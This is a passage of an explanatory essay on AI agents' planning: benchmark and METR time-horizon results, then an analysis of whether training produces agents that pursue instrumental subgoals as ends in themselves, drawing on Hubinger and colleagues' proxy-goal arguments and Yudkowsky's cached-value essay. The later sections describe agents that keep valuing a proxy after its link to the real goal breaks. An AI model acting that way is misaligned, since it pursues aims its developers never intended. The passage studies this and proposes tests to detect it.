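| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (specialised planner) | 204 | 204 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Some tasks had hundreds of blocks, and GPT-5 found a valid plan with 1,729 steps in one domain. Searching through all sequences of that length would be impossible. In its reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro often used the polynomial-time method of putting every block on the table first, which explains how it could produce long plans for blocks.

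The results by domain fit the same explanation. Corrêa and colleagues found that language models did especially well in domains where the same pattern of actions repeats. In one such domain, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 tasks and Scorpion Maidu solved 30. In the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, Gemini solved 15 and Scorpion Maidu solved 22. The specialised planners ran on a single processor core for at most 30 minutes per task, while the language models used far more computation. Specialised planners are still much better at finding the shortest plan.

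Older tests no longer distinguish the best models well. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 97% on the benchmark PlanBench without help from a formal planner.

Agents perform worse when they have to discover what their actions can do. *PlanBench-XL* (2026) gave models large collections of software tools to explore and combine. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 77% accuracy, but most other models stayed below 60%. In *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026), every model was less accurate when it had to predict its next three actions instead of one, even though it could see the results of earlier actions.

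A shorter horizon doesn't always help. In *CEO-Bench* (2026), the agent's task is to maximise the cash balance of a simulated company. In a version shortened from 500 days to 50, no tested model finished with more cash than it started with.

Another approach, used in *Belief-State Engine* (2026), is to have a separate program update the belief and give it to the language model at each step. The paper tests this on the tiger problem and a simulated cyberattack. It points out that the combined system is a policy on beliefs, which is the form an optimal POMDP policy can take. That doesn't make the system's policy optimal, because the language model still chooses the action and may choose badly.

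### A working week, and what it doesn't measure

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Cotra reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (March 2026) that the horizon was about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 66 hours) for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. METR published an update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

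Exhaustive search couldn't produce this kind of growth. If a 5-hour task required only ten decisions with 20 options each, an exhaustive search would cover about 10¹³ sequences. For a 40-hour task with eight times as many decisions, it would cover about 10¹⁰⁴. The improvement must have come from something else, such as better estimates, fewer mistakes or greater use of structure. METR's figures don't show how much each contributed.

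Human time is also an imperfect measure of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that uncertainty about human completion times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.

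AI agents can perform much worse at work than on these tests. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates of the 80% success horizon based on METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported that none of the six models the research group Epoch AI tried on its own work met the standard it expects of employees.

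METR's newer tests suggest one reason for the gap. METR asked models to design evaluations of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the results useful. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) notes that training by trial and error works well when a computer can check the answer, but is harder when success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm. The same problem affects stored values, because an agent that seldom finds out whether an early decision was good has little evidence of how much similar decisions are worth.

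### Storing an estimate is not the same as wanting the subgoal

Three claims are easy to confuse: that an agent stores estimates, that the estimates are inaccurate, and that the agent comes to pursue subgoals for their own sake.

The complexity results are good evidence that agents need to store information. In the tree with one rewarding leaf, an agent that reliably finds the reward with few queries must have started with some information about where the reward is. This information could be a value for each branch or the address of the leaf.

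The results also show that, under a widely believed assumption, compressed estimates are necessarily too inaccurate for good decisions in some worlds. In other worlds, such as the one with sixty fair coins, a small table holds the exact values.

Neither result implies that an agent will want a subgoal for its own sake. A chess program may use nine points as a crude estimate of a queen's value and still sacrifice the queen when its search finds a checkmate.

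The usual definitions don't separate these cases very clearly. The page *terminal vs instrumental* on the forum LessWrong describes a terminal preference as one the agent derives locally, without looking at further consequences. But a robot that reads the value 0.42 for the key from a table also doesn't look at further consequences at that moment. The difference is in what would happen if the robot learned that the key no longer opened anything.

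To conclude that an agent will keep pursuing the subgoal in that situation, one needs several premises about training:

- Training produces an agent that chooses between plans by predicting their results.
- The subgoal and the final goal almost always occur together during training.
- Valuing the subgoal directly is easier for training to produce than valuing the final goal and representing the link between them.
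- The agent keeps valuing the subgoal after it learns that the link has broken.

Whether training produces agents that plan depends partly on how varied their tasks are. Hubinger and colleagues use a simple model in which training has a total of P units of optimisation to spend. Producing an agent that can contribute x units of its own search in each situation costs f(x). Training divides the rest among N situations, each of which needs different behaviour. The total for each situation is then

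$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

If f(x) = 10x, one more unit of search takes ten units of tuning, or 10/N units for each of N situations. Search is therefore worthwhile when there are more than ten situations. Variety in situations favours agents that plan for themselves over agents that only follow stored rules, but it doesn't determine what the planning agents aim for.

For the second premise, Hubinger and colleagues imagine a button that always turns on a lamp ten seconds later. The reward depends on the lamp, but an agent that wants to press the button behaves just like one that wants the lamp lit. Since the reward arrives only after the delay, one can tell from the data that it comes from the lamp. Training may still fail to distinguish the two agents, because it selects agents by their behavior, not their goals.

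Their argument for the third premise is that a link between a subgoal and the final goal doesn't help an agent that can't yet pursue the subgoal. Gradual training may therefore make an agent good at pursuing proxies first and attach it to the final goal later, if at all. A penalty for slow computation could strengthen the preference for proxies, but would also make agents that search less likely to arise. These arguments are theoretical, and the measurements of current agents don't test them because they record whether an agent finishes a task, not why it values the steps along the way.

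### Revising a value when circumstances change

In his essay, Yudkowsky most directly opposes the last of these premises, that the value persists after the link breaks. In his example, a shopper picks up the car keys to drive to a supermarket for chocolate, then hears on the radio that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate there. The shopper puts the keys back, because they were valuable only as a way to get chocolate. When a shortcut of this kind fails, a sensible planner will "toss away the cached value and compute out the actual expected utility".

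This kind of revision can take very little computation, because the shopper doesn't have to compare every possible plan for the day. Checking whether each step of a 30-step plan still leads to the next takes 30 checks, while ten options at each step allow 10³⁰ plans. A broken link shows that the earlier steps have lost their purpose, even if the agent hasn't found a new plan.

However, the agent has to know what each value depends on. A robot that stores only the number 0.42 for the key has no record that this value depends on the door. Yudkowsky acknowledges a similar limitation in people: "We probably don't even store the whole history of how values got there."

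Even a complete record wouldn't always make revision easy. In the world with coins and cards, the agent gets its reward only if the final pattern satisfies the formula on the cards. If the agent could always update the subgoal's value quickly after a clause was added, it could decide whether any formula is satisfiable by starting with no clauses and adding them one by one. Updating the value after adding one clause can therefore be as hard as solving an NP-complete problem. An agent that fails at such an update is mistaken about what the subgoal is worth, but it may still want only the final goal.

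Yudkowsky argues that an agent could care only about spreading its genes and still eat, because it would understand that starving prevents reproduction. Hubinger and colleagues don't dispute that such an agent is possible, but they think it might need an infeasible amount of computation. A child with only this goal would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers their chance of reproducing twenty years later. Evolution instead gave people a direct aversion to pain, which persists even in those who have decided not to have children.

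How easily an artificial agent's values can change depends on how it learns. If each failed trip for the key reduces the key's stored value by a tenth, seven trips reduce it by more than half. If learning stops when training ends, the stored value stays at 0.42 however many trips fail. The agent may still act correctly if it can reason about the new situation and override the old estimate.

Gloor (2015), in *Means and Ends*, explains that people can mistake an instrumental value for a terminal one when the two usually occur together, and recommends thought experiments that separate them. The same method could work on an agent. A tester could remove the door, make sure the agent knows it is gone, and leave the key where getting it takes a little effort. An agent that had been relying on an outdated estimate should now leave the key alone. If the agent keeps making the effort to get the key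 in many versions of the test, and its other choices show that it understands the door is gone, that is evidence that it wants the key itself.
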